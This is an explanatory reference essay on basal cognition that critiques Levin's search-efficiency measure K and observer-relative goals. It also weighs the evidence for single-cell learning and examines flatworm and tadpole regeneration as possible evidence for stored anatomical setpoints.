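| Element | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | Configurations that matter to the problem, including the start and the goal | About 500 patches of the cell's outer layer | Cell densities and voltages along the body |
| Operators, *O* | Elementary moves, each with a cost | Pushing out a pseudopod, a temporary foot about 3 µm long | Cells dividing, migrating, specialising and switching genes on or off |
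| Constraints, *C* | Moves that are physically impossible | Protrusions that would tear the membrane | Moves that break the rules fixing the head and tail ends, or strain the tissue too far |
| Evaluation, *E* | A score for each state | Energy spent per unit of distance | Difference from the normal ratio of length to width |
| Horizon, *H* | How many steps ahead the system effectively looks | About 1 | About 22,000 |

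Their measure of intelligence is search efficiency, *K*:

*K* = log₁₀(expected cost of a random walk ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

The random walk chooses among the available moves without preference. A system that searches no more efficiently than this has a *K* of 0. *K* rises by one for each tenfold reduction in the resources used, so a system with a *K* of 2 reaches its goal with a hundredth of the resources the random walk needs.

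The amoeba is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which lives in soil and crawls toward a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose a cell has to travel ten times its own length, so *L* = 100 µm. In experiments that tracked single cells, they wandered with a diffusion coefficient, *D*, of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. A random walk would take roughly *L*²/*D*, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, to cover the distance. A cell that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, which gives a *K* of 2.18 to 2.30.

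Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula, *L*²/2*D*, would lower *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00. The 100-second figure may matter more. They describe the cell as pushing out a 3 µm pseudopod about every 15 seconds. If it advanced the full 3 µm each time, it would need 500 seconds, and *K* would be about 1.5.

Flatworms in barium chloride lost their heads and had grown barium-tolerant ones by day 37. In the new heads, the activity of about 2,700 genes had changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance depends on changing ten of these genes together, and that only one of the roughly 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten works. In their calculation, each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries a new set every 30 hours, the time between cell divisions. Trying every set would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The real worms took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

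Levin and Resnik call this estimate conservative because it leaves out the rest of the genome and everything that happens to proteins after cells make them. But the number ten is a supposition, and *K* is extremely sensitive to it. With five genes, *K* is about 8.6. With two, a random search would take about 45 days, hardly longer than the worms took, and *K* would be about 0.1. Levin and Resnik say that the worms solved the problem with "just a handful of genes". The calculation also assumes that no change helps unless the cells make all ten together. Most of the 10²¹ comes from this assumption. If each useful change helped a little by itself, cells could find the ten one at a time in at most about 27,000 trials, which is fewer than the number of stem cells.

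Neither calculation uses the states in the table, the evaluation or the horizon. The amoeba's *K* comes from travel over open ground, and the flatworm's from sets of genes. The gap between horizons of 1 and 22,000 also means little, because it depends on the length of a step. Chis-Ciure and Levin used steps of 0.3 seconds for the amoeba. For the worm, they divided a six-hour phase of the stem cells' division cycle into one-second steps. With six-hour steps, the worm's horizon would also be 1.

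They also say that *K* adds up across the independent stages of a search, which would let biologists find the level of an organism that contributes most. This is true if a blind searcher would have to get every stage right at once, but not if the stages are completed one after another. An amoeba that makes the same trip twice doubles both its own travel time and the random walker's, so its *K* for the two trips together stays near 2 instead of rising to 4.

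### A marble with a higher score than an amoeba

A marble is a useful test of *K* because almost nobody thinks marbles have goals. The example is this reference's own, not Chis-Ciure and Levin's. A marble rolling from the top to the bottom of a sloping track with 1,000 positions passes through each position once, which takes about 1,000 steps.

A random walker in the marble's place is equally likely to step up or down, and turns back when it reaches the top. After *n* steps, it is typically about √*n* positions from where it started, so it needs about 1,000², or 1,000,000, steps to reach the bottom. That gives the marble a *K* of log₁₀(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = 3, which is higher than the amoeba's.

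A longer track would raise the marble's *K* further, to 4 with 10,000 positions. The amoeba's *K* also rises with distance, because the time for a random walk grows with the square of the distance, while the time for a direct trip grows only in proportion to it. If an experimenter moved the chemical's source ten times farther away and the cell could still detect it, the cell's *K* would rise by 1 without any change in the cell. This is awkward for a measure that is supposed to correct for the task's difficulty.

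Chis-Ciure and Levin would probably answer that the random walk was an unfair baseline for the marble. They write that *K* is only as good as its null model, and that the random walker must have the same moves available as the agent and use the same resources for each move. A marble cannot roll uphill by itself, so if the constraints forbid uphill moves, the random walker has only one move at each position, takes 1,000 steps like the marble, and *K* falls to 0. A random walk is a reasonable baseline for an amoeba, because an amoeba can crawl in any direction and does so when it has no chemical to follow.

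This deals with the marble but not with a microscopic bead in water. Water molecules knock the bead about, so it wanders at random on a level surface and drifts downward on a slope. A physicist could measure both motions much as biologists measured them in the amoeba, and the bead would get a *K* above 0 on any long enough slope.

Their definition of intelligence gives a better answer, because it requires a system to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles. They represent an obstacle as a forbidden move that the system discovers only when it falls within its horizon. A peg glued to the track would stop the marble from reaching the bottom, whereas an amoeba can often crawl around an obstacle. However, the formula for *K* has no term for obstacles, and the amoeba got its score on open ground. A fairer comparison would measure *K* for both on courses with unfamiliar obstacles. The flatworm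 example comes closer to this, since planarians do not encounter barium in the wild.

### Whose goal is it?

Levin's refusal to use quotation marks is in tension with a core tenet of TAME, that estimates of a system's intelligence depend on the observer and "say as much about the observer" as about the system. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe cognitive claims as observer-relative and deny that they are a unique ground truth. Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency "observer-dependent (not objective)", but they want to use experiments to judge such claims by their objective benefit.

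Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call Levin's work a prime example of goal language whose intended meaning is unclear. They were surprised that Dennett, given his usual view of goals, co-wrote a 2020 essay with Levin that in parts reads as though cells really have goals.

Levin and Resnik write that a goal exists whenever the tools of goal-based science give good prediction and control. This makes the goal's existence depend on the tools, and people have different tools. Dependence on observers would be harmless if it affected only whether a goal is detected, and Levin could then drop the quotation marks. Whether an astronomer detects a faint star, for example, depends on the telescope, but the star exists either way.

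Suppose one laboratory is good at editing genes and another at changing the voltages of tissues, and each finds its own method the easiest way to make a worm grow a second head. By the test of efficiency, the first laboratory should treat the tissue as a mechanism to rewire, and the second should treat the same tissue as a system with a setpoint. Levin could reply that the test refers to the best method anyone could have, but which method is best also depends on what one wants to do. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a button should use food, and a vet who wants to cure its infection should use a drug, so the pigeon belongs at different points on the scale for different purposes. The best model for predicting a system can also differ from the best model for controlling it. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot control it.

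So "best prediction and control" has a single answer only after someone has chosen the purpose, the tools and how to measure effort. Levin seems willing to accept this, since he and Chis-Ciure write that several observers can usefully interpret the same physical events in different ways. It is less clear that he can accept it and still say, without qualification, that the tissue has a goal.

*K* depends on a similar choice, because someone has to pick the goal state. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the amoeba's destination as a patch of nutrients. But starving cells of this species release cyclic AMP and crawl toward it, which gathers them into a single mass, so the destination could just as well be other amoebae. *K* is the same either way, because the formula includes only the resources needed to get there. The choice makes a large difference for the flatworm. It needed 37 days to grow a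 head that works in barium, but if the goal was to stay alive, it had already succeeded without a head.

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that researchers have to infer a system's goals by working backwards from the paths it takes, rather than choosing whatever goals they like. One way to do this would be to calculate *K* for many possible destinations and see which gets the highest score. For the amoeba, the source of the chemical would score higher than an equally distant spot on the opposite side of the dish, so nobody would have to assume that the source was the goal. But by the same method, the marble's goal would be the bottom of the track.

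Critics of strong goal talk run into the same difficulty. Bourrat and Barron propose a rough test of whether something is a candidate for having goals, which is whether it could still maintain itself if it were taken out and put back at a random place in its normal environment. Many cells pass, but most tissues fail. A skin graft, for instance, dies without a blood supply, though Bourrat and Barron note that grafts in planarians do better. They admit that the choice of a normal environment is partly arbitrary and that a goal depends on the time span considered. For example, it is equally legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to have offspring.

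An observer's choice can still lead to a fact about the cell, much as measuring a car's speed relative to the road leads to a fact about the car. Two biologists who agree on a destination, a cost and a baseline should get the same *K*. They should also find the same difference in *K* between a normal amoeba and a mutant with damaged receptors.

Comparing the amoeba's 2 with the flatworm's 21 is much less informative, because the first number comes from wandering across a surface and the second from guessing sets of genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin recognise this problem for brain tissue. A random walk through a small piece of cortex could vary the strengths of its connections, its firing rates or whole sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would change *K*. They rightly see it as a virtue that researchers using the measure must state such choices openly, but stating them does not make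 the numbers comparable.

When people say that a dog wants its dinner, they usually mean more than a conditional fact of this kind. They mean that the dog wants it whether or not anyone is trying to predict the dog's behavior. Levin has a possible reply, because he counts the system itself among the observers that try to predict and control it. A person could then be the observer their own goals depend on, since people keep track of their goals. For the reply to apply to a tissue, the tissue would need some internal way of keeping track of its goals, such as a record of the finished anatomy that guides its cells as they grow.

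## Do single cells learn and remember?

For a tissue to keep track of a goal, something in it would have to store information and use it later. The simplest place to look for this ability is a single cell. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether single cells can learn, partly because "learning" can mean so many things. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) define it broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that depends on an organism's experience. They admit that this definition also includes maturation and changes in motivation, such as hunger. Most experiments therefore look for narrower kinds of learning, either habituation or associative learning.

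### Telling learning from fatigue

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated harmless stimulus that is not due to fatigue or sensory adaptation. For example, a sea slug may shrink back from a touch less and less as the touches continue. This doesn't count as habituation if it happens because the slug's muscles are tired or because its skin has stopped registering the touch, as a person's skin stops registering a watch strap. Tang and Marshall (2018), in *Cell learning*, use the sea slug to introduce habituation in single cells.

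Rest restores the response in all of these cases, so recovery alone shows little. A better test is stimulus specificity. If the slug ignores the touch but still shrinks back from something else, its muscles are working. Another test is dishabituation, in which an unfamiliar stimulus brings back the response to the original touch. This suggests the skin was registering the touch all along, but it isn't conclusive, because a strong stimulus can temporarily make an animal respond more to everything, an effect called sensitization.

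Sensitization is a bigger problem in tests of associative learning, a lasting change in response caused by the pairing of two events rather than by exposure to either alone. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. But a dog that has just had several meals in a laboratory might salivate at any sound there. Researchers can test for this with an unpaired control, a second group of dogs that gets the same sounds and food at unrelated times. If only the first group salivates at the sound, the pairing caused the response. A group that hears the sound but never gets food cannot show this, because it lacks both the food and the pairing.

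### Ignoring a tap

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. Jennings, a zoologist whom Lyon calls a forerunner of the field, repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeselii* cells. A cell would bend away, then change the beating of its cilia (the hairs that drive water past it), then contract, and finally let go of its anchor and leave. Since the stimulus had stayed the same, Jennings concluded that something inside the cell had changed, and he took care to rule out fatigue. Experts stopped believing him after another laboratory failed to repeat the result, although it had used a different species.

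In *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviors in a single-cell eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) filmed the species Jennings had studied. Individual cells varied considerably, but the behaviours tended to come in the order he reported. The choice between contracting and detaching was consistent with a fair coin toss. Gershman and colleagues, who include Gunawardena, say this vindicated Jennings. It does vindicate his observations, but Dexter and colleagues describe the sequence as distinct from habituation and conditioning. A cell that escalates its response must carry some trace of the earlier irritation, but a chemical that builds up while the irritation lasts would be enough.

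The evidence for habituation is much stronger in the related species *Stentor coeruleus*, which contracts into a ball when someone taps its dish. It cannot feed while contracted, so it gains by ignoring harmless taps. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports the largest test so far. A small motor tapped each dish 60 times, then another 60 times after a rest of one to five hours. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart. The experiment tested 100 cells at each of twelve combinations of tap interval and rest.

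With taps a minute apart, a typical *Stentor* cell's chance of contracting fell by half after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the same drop took about 36% fewer taps. Animals also relearn faster than they learn, an effect biologists call potentiation. But after the rest the cells had regained only about 70% of their original readiness to contract, so the second drop may have taken fewer taps just because they hadn't fully recovered. One of the paper's reviewers had seen faster relearning in earlier *Stentor* experiments and had always suspected this.

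The paper answers the suspicion with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose a cell has one memory, *x*, which might be the amount of some substance inside it. Taps, *u*, change *x*, and *x* sets the cell's chance of contracting, *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*)

*y* = *g*(*x*, *u*)

If each value of *y* corresponds to only one value of *x*, then a cell with a 50% chance of contracting has the same *x* in the first series as in the second, and should learn at the same speed from that point on. A head start would let the second series skip the beginning of the learning curve but not change the rest. But the learning speeds differed at the same value of *y* in all twelve combinations, which persuaded the reviewer. The cell seems to need a second, slower memory that affects how fast the first one changes.

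Biologists also know something about the molecular basis of this memory. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that two drugs that block the making of new proteins made *Stentor* habituate faster, although such drugs generally impair lasting memories in animals. UCSF (2026), where the work was done, stresses that the cell uses molecular machinery similar to that of neurons. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, suggests that the cell stores the memory by tagging proteins it already has, and that blocking new ones freed energy for the tagging. *Stentor* may therefore share these parts with neurons, but the opposite effect of the drugs suggests that the parts work together differently.

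In 1988 the biologist David Wood traced habituation in *Stentor* to the channels it uses to detect touch. If the memory is a change in these channels, it is hard to distinguish from sensory adaptation, which the definition of habituation excludes. The best reason for still calling it habituation is that the slower memory lasts for hours after the cell has begun responding again, which one would not expect from ordinary adaptation.

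The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over a whole dish. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made slime moulds cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid, at doses that did them no harm. The slime moulds hesitated at first, but after several days of crossings they moved over a treated bridge about as readily as others crossed a plain one. After two days without the substance, they avoided it again. Those used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not simply become less responsive in general.

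A later experiment from the same laboratory found what may be the memory itself. Boussard and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, accustomed slime moulds to salt and then let them dry into a dormant state. A month later, the revived slime moulds still tolerated salt and still contained the extra sodium they had absorbed in training. Two hours of forced sodium uptake produced the same tolerance without training. Boussard and colleagues call the sodium a "circulating memory". A sceptic could say that a slime mould already containing extra sodium is simply less affected by salt. Both descriptions seem accurate, and together they suggest that a memory may require no more than a residue of the stimulus.

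### Linking two events

In the early 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to condition *Paramecium aurelia*, a free-swimming single cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third dip. When she later put in a clean wire, more of the cells clung to it than before training. Neither an untrained group nor a group exposed only to the clean wire showed this change. In further experiments, the trained cells did not respond in the dark. They retained the effect three hours after spaced training, but not after training without long breaks. She later reported retention for up to 12 hours.

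Gelber's critic Donald Jensen thought that bacteria left in the water were attracting the cells. Gelber replied that she stirred the water between trials, and that he had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her result but found that stirring the water vigorously after the last training trial eliminated it. They concluded that the stirring had dispersed leftover food from around the wire.

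Gershman and colleagues offer another explanation. Stirring spread the bacteria everywhere, and a signal loses its power when food becomes as common without it as with it. This is possible, but in the classic experiments on rats, shocks unrelated to the signal came throughout training, not once at the end. The psychologist James McConnell objected more simply that a well-trained rat might not run its maze either if somebody had just shaken it. Gershman and colleagues' judgment that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning seems too strong. Her controls show that the bacteria mattered, but not that they had to come with the wire. A group that received the same bacteria away from the wire would have tested this directly.

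A 1979 experiment on *Paramecium* came closer. The cells learned to avoid a vibration that came with an electric shock. Gershman and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the vibrations and shocks were randomly timed with respect to each other, which is the right control. But *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that a vibration-and-shock experiment on *Paramecium*, apparently the same one, did not rule out sensitization. Since the two accounts seem to disagree about whether the experiment included the crucial control, the best remedy is to repeat it.

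Gershman's own group has now tried conditioning *Stentor* and describes the work in a preprint by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the group gave dishes of a few dozen cells a weak tap, which made few of them contract, then a strong tap one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению* reports that the share of cells contracting at the weak tap rose sharply over the first ten pairs, then declined as the pairs continued. Cells that received only weak taps showed no such rise.

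That comparison shows that the strong taps made a difference, but this might be sensitization, in which a jolted cell contracts more readily at any tap for a while. Naked Science also reports that the effect weakened when the gap between the weak and strong taps grew, which counts somewhat against sensitization. If a new pair still came every 45 seconds, a longer gap would put each weak tap sooner after the previous strong one, when a sensitized cell should respond most readily. But a cell needs about 45 seconds to stretch out again after contracting, so it would also have had less time to recover before the weak tap. Giving weak and strong taps at unrelated times would again be the clearest test.

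*Amoeba proteus* normally crawls toward the negative side of an electric field. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, placed an attractive chemical on the positive side, and many amoebae crawled that way instead. When these amoebae were moved to a fresh chamber with the field but no chemical, most still crawled toward the positive side, and the habit lasted 44 minutes on average. Testing only amoebae that had already gone the unusual way could have selected cells that were insensitive to the field, but such cells should wander in both directions, and these mostly went one way. In this respect the result is more impressive than Gelber's, though the memory was much shorter.

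### Kidney cells and simulated genes

Learning would help free-living cells survive, but it is less obvious why a cell inside a body should learn. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) tested such cells for an effect seen in students, who remember more from several short sessions than from one long one. They used human kidney cells and cells from a tumour of early nerve tissue, and added a gene that makes the cells glow when CREB, a protein that helps neurons form lasting memories, is active. Four three-minute pulses of a chemical, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than a single twelve-minute pulse. Blocking CREB, or an enzyme called ERK that acts on it, removed the difference.

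The experiment shows that the timing of a signal can leave a lasting trace in a cell that isn't a neuron. It doesn't show that kidney cells learn anything useful, since the response was a glow that the experimenters had engineered into the cells. They also didn't pair two stimuli. The result may matter most for understanding brains, because it suggests that some of the benefit of spaced practice comes from chemistry inside single cells.

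Levin's group has looked for conditioning in computer models of gene regulatory networks. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021) took published models from many organisms and searched each for three genes where switching on the first triggered a response in the third, but switching on the second did not. They then switched on the first two together, and later the second alone. In some networks, the second gene now triggered the response, although the connections between the genes had not changed.

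A made-up circuit, much simpler than theirs, shows how this is possible. A chemical *U* always switches on the response gene, *R*. A neutral chemical, *N*, does so only if a memory gene, *M*, is on. *M* comes on when *U* and *N* are present together, and then keeps itself on:

*M* (next) = *M* or (*U* and *N*)

*R* (next) = *U* or (*N* and *M*)

| Step | *U* | *N* | *M* afterwards | *R* afterwards |
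|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chemical alone | Off | On | Off | Off |
| *U* alone | On | Off | Off | On |
| Both together | On | On | On | On |
| Neutral chemical alone again | Off | On | On | On |

The circuit would pass an unpaired control, because giving *U* and *N* at separate times never switches on *M*. By the behavioural definition, the circuit has learned an association, although it can never unlearn it. The wiring stays fixed, and the memory is the state of one gene.

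A result like this shows that the interactions in a model are enough to produce conditioning. Whether a living cell does the same depends on whether the model includes the right genes and connections and whether the memory survives random fluctuations and cell division. A model in which each gene is either on or off also leaves out how much of each product the cell makes. To test a prediction from Biswas and colleagues, a laboratory could give one batch of cells two drugs together and another batch the same drugs at separate times, then later give both batches the second drug alone.

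The same caution applies to models of habituation. Ellipse's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes a study in which networks with fast and slow reactions behaved much like a habituating *Stentor*, but the researchers studied equations, not cells. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitization and the benefit of spacing. If very small circuits can do these things, it is more likely that real cells do them too, but less likely that we can infer much from them about a cell's other mental capacities.

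### How much has been repeated?

Loy and colleagues (2021) reviewed associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms in *Where association ends*, and concluded that the single-cell findings were poorly replicated. Gershman and colleagues recount a history that gives this conclusion plenty of support. Experiments in which *Paramecium* had to avoid heat or shocks gave inconsistent results, and some may have measured changes in the water rather than learning. In other experiments, *Paramecium* got faster at escaping downward from a narrow tube, apparently because it had learned the way out. When Hinkle and Wood then tested *Stentor* with the exit at the top, the cells still swam downward more often.

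Defenders of single-cell learning reply that sceptics have accepted failures more readily than successes. The failed repeat of Jennings's work stood for decades even though it used the wrong species. Gershman and colleagues argue that what one species of *Stentor* learns may be irrelevant to another, so experimenters need to choose tasks that matter to the organism they are testing. De la Fuente's group has since reported conditioning in more species of amoeba, although a repeat by another laboratory would be stronger evidence. *The Scientist* quotes Gershman as saying that the idea of single-cell learning "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

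Both sides can draw on recent work with flatworms, which have brains and were a standard example of conditioning in simple animals. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that neither the original light-and-shock method nor newer ones worked. In one test, 18 worms received dim ultraviolet light paired with shocks over five blocks of training. Their responses changed by −0.07 per block (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.08), so there was no sign of learning. Defenders can say that a failed experiment doesn't show that an organism is unable to learn. But the failure also shows that a famous result can fail when somebody repeats it carefully, and most of the single-cell results have not been carefully repeated.

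Habituation in *Stentor* is about as well established as findings of this kind get, while conditioning in single cells is plausible but unproven. McGivernLab, a philosophy of science group at the University of Wollongong, lists Loy and the *Stentor* biologist Wallace Marshall as speakers at a workshop in November 2026. The announcement says it is unresolved whether tests designed for animals can be straightforwardly applied to microorganisms.

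### Memory without a goal

Suppose that all the disputed experiments turn out to be right. It would still not follow that the cells have goals. The standard simple model of habituation is a leaky integrator, which works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each tap adds to the level, *x*, and the level drains away at a rate set by a constant, *τ*:

d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *x*/*τ*

The higher the level *x*, the less likely the cell is to contract. The level depends on earlier taps, so the cell has a memory, and it habituates and recovers. Without taps, *x* returns to zero, but zero is only an attractor, like the bottom of the marble's bowl, because nothing in the equation compares *x* with a target.

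Wood found in 1969 that habituation in *Stentor* depended on the number of taps, not the number of contractions. The large *Stentor* experiment supports this, since cells that contracted more readily at the start did not habituate in fewer taps. If habituation returned the cell to a target, such as a preferred rate of contraction, contractions should drive the learning. The memory seems to depend on what happens to the cell rather than on how far its behaviour is from a preferred level. *Stentor* may have setpoints elsewhere, for instance in its chemistry, but habituation is not evidence of one.

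Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) describe the cell even more simply, as a machine that switches at random between two states, with odds that depend on the timing of the taps. Natural selection presumably favoured this mechanism because a cell that ignores harmless taps eats more. Habituation would then serve an end in Lyon's sense, though nothing in the cell need represent that end. Marshall seems aware of this difference, since in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism* he puts quotation marks around "trying" when he asks what the cell is trying to learn.

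Some non-living materials have memories too. If a physicist shears a thick suspension of particles back and forth by the same distance many times, the particles settle into an arrangement that this movement no longer disturbs. A later test can recover the distance from the arrangement. Few people would say this memory gives the suspension a goal. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025) compares memory in disordered materials with the way simple organisms adapt to changing surroundings.

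Having a goal requires the ability to store information, even on the control-theory reading, because a setpoint is a stored value. The work on *Stentor* therefore removes one reason for doubting that cells have goals.

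## Do regenerating tissues work toward a stored target?

In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) accepts that no single cell in a salamander's regrowing leg knows what a finger is, but he concludes that the tissue as a whole "clearly has a setpoint" for its anatomy. He infers that if a tissue reaches the same form from different starting points and stops there, it must hold a representation of that form.

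This inference is hasty, because the same reasoning would imply that the marble in its bowl has a target. Levin's case therefore depends on experiments in which researchers seem to have changed the target, or made a tissue reach it in an unusual way. Most of these experiments come from his own laboratory.

### Worms that stay two-headed

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off flatworms and put the middle pieces in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions. After about three days they moved the pieces to plain water. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of the pieces had a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear shape.

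Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, but its effect lasted. When Durant and colleagues cut both heads off the two-headed worms in plain water, every middle piece grew two heads again. Repeated cuts gave the same result for months, until the worms were too small to cut. Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009), in *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, had already found that such changes could be permanent.

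When Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, nearly a quarter grew two heads. This was more of a surprise, because researchers usually assume that normal-looking animals escaped the effects of a treatment.

| Worms before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Octanol | 593 | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
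| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | A drug that shifts voltage | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Normal-looking after octanol | The same voltage drug | 100 | 1% grew two heads |

Two-headed worms never went back to one head by themselves. If each cut continued to make 23% of the normal-looking worms two-headed, fewer than half of them would still have one head after three cuts.

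Durant and colleagues found an electrical difference between these hidden-pattern worms and ordinary ones. In an ordinary worm, head cells are depolarised compared with tail cells, meaning that they are less negative inside. In hidden-pattern worms that later grew two heads, the tail was depolarised too. They found no second brain in hidden-pattern worms, no sign in the tail of the head genes they tested, and a normal distribution of dividing stem cells.

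However, the comparison included only hidden-pattern worms that later grew two heads. To know whether voltage predicts which worms will grow two, we would also need readings from those that grew one. If their tails were also depolarised, as Durant and colleagues assume in their model, then the voltage pattern marks a worm with about a one-in-four chance of growing a second head. The dye they used also showed only the outermost layers of cells.

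Changing the voltage gives better evidence. The drug in the last two rows of the table blocks an ion pump and makes flatworm cells more negative inside. It turned about a third of the two-headed worms back into one-headed ones, which stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the untreated controls kept growing two heads. Voltage, or something else the pump affects, therefore helps determine how many heads a worm grows.

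### Scrambled faces and poisoned heads

Levin's group also disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, jaws and other facial organs were in the wrong places. Levin reports that the organs moved along unnatural paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. If each organ had moved its usual distance in its usual direction, the frog's organs would have been misplaced too. McMillen and Levin describe the movements as reducing the error between the current face and the target.

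Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) found limits to this correction in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*. They exposed frog embryos to one of two drugs and measured the tadpoles' faces when they began to feed and again before metamorphosis. Thioridazine gave tadpoles misshapen eyes and mouths. By the second measurement, eye proportions and mouth angle were normal, but parts of the jaw cartilage were not. In tadpoles exposed to ivermectin, the defects stayed or got worse. Their eye proportions were normal at the first measurement but abnormal at the second, which is hard to explain if the tissue was comparing the eyes with a normal target.

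Levin could reply that ivermectin changed the target itself. The drug opens chloride channels, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that it can produce two-headed flatworms when the water contains the right amount of chloride. This is a reasonable defence, but it requires a way to measure the target separately from the outcome. Otherwise he could say that the target survived whenever a face was corrected and changed whenever it wasn't, so no face could count as evidence against a target.

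Barium poses a different kind of challenge to flatworms because it blocks their potassium channels, yet they can regrow heads that tolerate it. Levin's group first studied this with RNA pooled from many worms, so they could not tell whether each worm had adapted in its own way. To find out, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium and 35 in plain water (*Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, 2026). Some of the barium worms died, but most lost their heads and regrew them.

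After 23 days, Kapsetaki and colleagues compared 12 fully regrown barium worms with six intact controls. Of about 39,700 genes, 69 were more active in the barium worms and 63 less active, including several that affect the flow of ions. Most of the worms seemed to share one pattern of gene activity, with a possible variant. In a separate experiment, gene activity differed little between worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of 30.

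Adaptation to barium is weak evidence for a stored anatomy, despite the high *K* that Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated for it. Flatworms regrow lost heads anyway, so only the tolerance is new. A cell that adjusted its channels until its voltage returned to normal would tolerate barium whether or not anything in the tissue stored the shape of a head. That voltage would be a real setpoint, but for a single cell. Differences in survival could also explain part of the result, because Kapsetaki and colleagues sequenced only worms that had fully regrown, and worms with other patterns of gene activity may have died or failed to recover.

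### One equation, two kinds of worm

A tissue with a setpoint for its anatomy has to compare its present shape with the stored one, but a system with several attractors, or stable outcomes, does not. Interactions among its parts produce these outcomes, and a treatment can move the system from one to another. In flatworms, these interactions include Wnt signalling, a chain of proteins that helps mark out the tail end. According to *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?*, fragments can grow heads all around their edges if researchers block production of β-catenin, a protein in this chain. According to the models in *Bioelectric memory*, many ordinary body cells could also hold either of two stable resting voltages if they had the right mix of ion channels.

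A simple equation shows how much of the flatworm data two attractors can explain. Let *v* be the voltage at the rear of a worm, scaled so that −1 is normal for a tail and +1 is normal for a head, and let *u* be the effect of a drug:

d*v*/d*t* = *v* − *v*³ + *u*

Without a drug, any negative *v* moves to −1 and any positive *v* moves to +1. In a normal worm, a drug with *u* = 1 raises the voltage from −1, and it crosses zero after about 1.4 units of time. If the drug stops after one unit, *v* has reached only about −0.3 and falls back to −1. If it stops after two units, *v* continues to +1 and stays there. As long as cutting doesn't change *v*, the worm will now grow two heads every time it is cut, in plain water and with the same genes. An opposite drug, with *u* = −1, applied for two units of time would permanently return it to one head.

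The equation therefore reproduces the lasting two-headed worms and their reset without any stored picture of a worm. But it doesn't reproduce the hidden-pattern worms, because in the equation a worm that fails to cross zero becomes completely normal again, and the real worms were still altered eight weeks later. They can't have been balanced at zero either, because the slightest disturbance would have tipped them to one side.

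A third attractor, with some randomness at each cut, would fix this, and Durant and colleagues propose something similar. In their model, a signal travels from head to tail through the gap junctions and keeps regrowth normal. A depolarised tail blocks the signal, so head-forming and tail-forming processes compete at the next wound, and sometimes a second head grows. Durant and colleagues call the signal a memory, but nothing in the model compares the worm's present shape with a finished one.

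Levin can reasonably reply that attractors and setpoints are compatible. His definition of goal-directedness lets a goal be modelled as an attractor, and he describes flatworm fragments as moving through a space with attractors for zero, one and two heads. Computer engineers use circuits with two stable states to store a one or a zero, and a tissue could likewise use an attractor to store its setpoint.

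So the dispute is about what the stored voltage does. It might work like the temperature set on a thermostat, as a value that the tissue compares with its present shape. Or it might work like a light switch, which stays on or off and determines what happens next without being compared with the state of the room.

### Looking for the comparison

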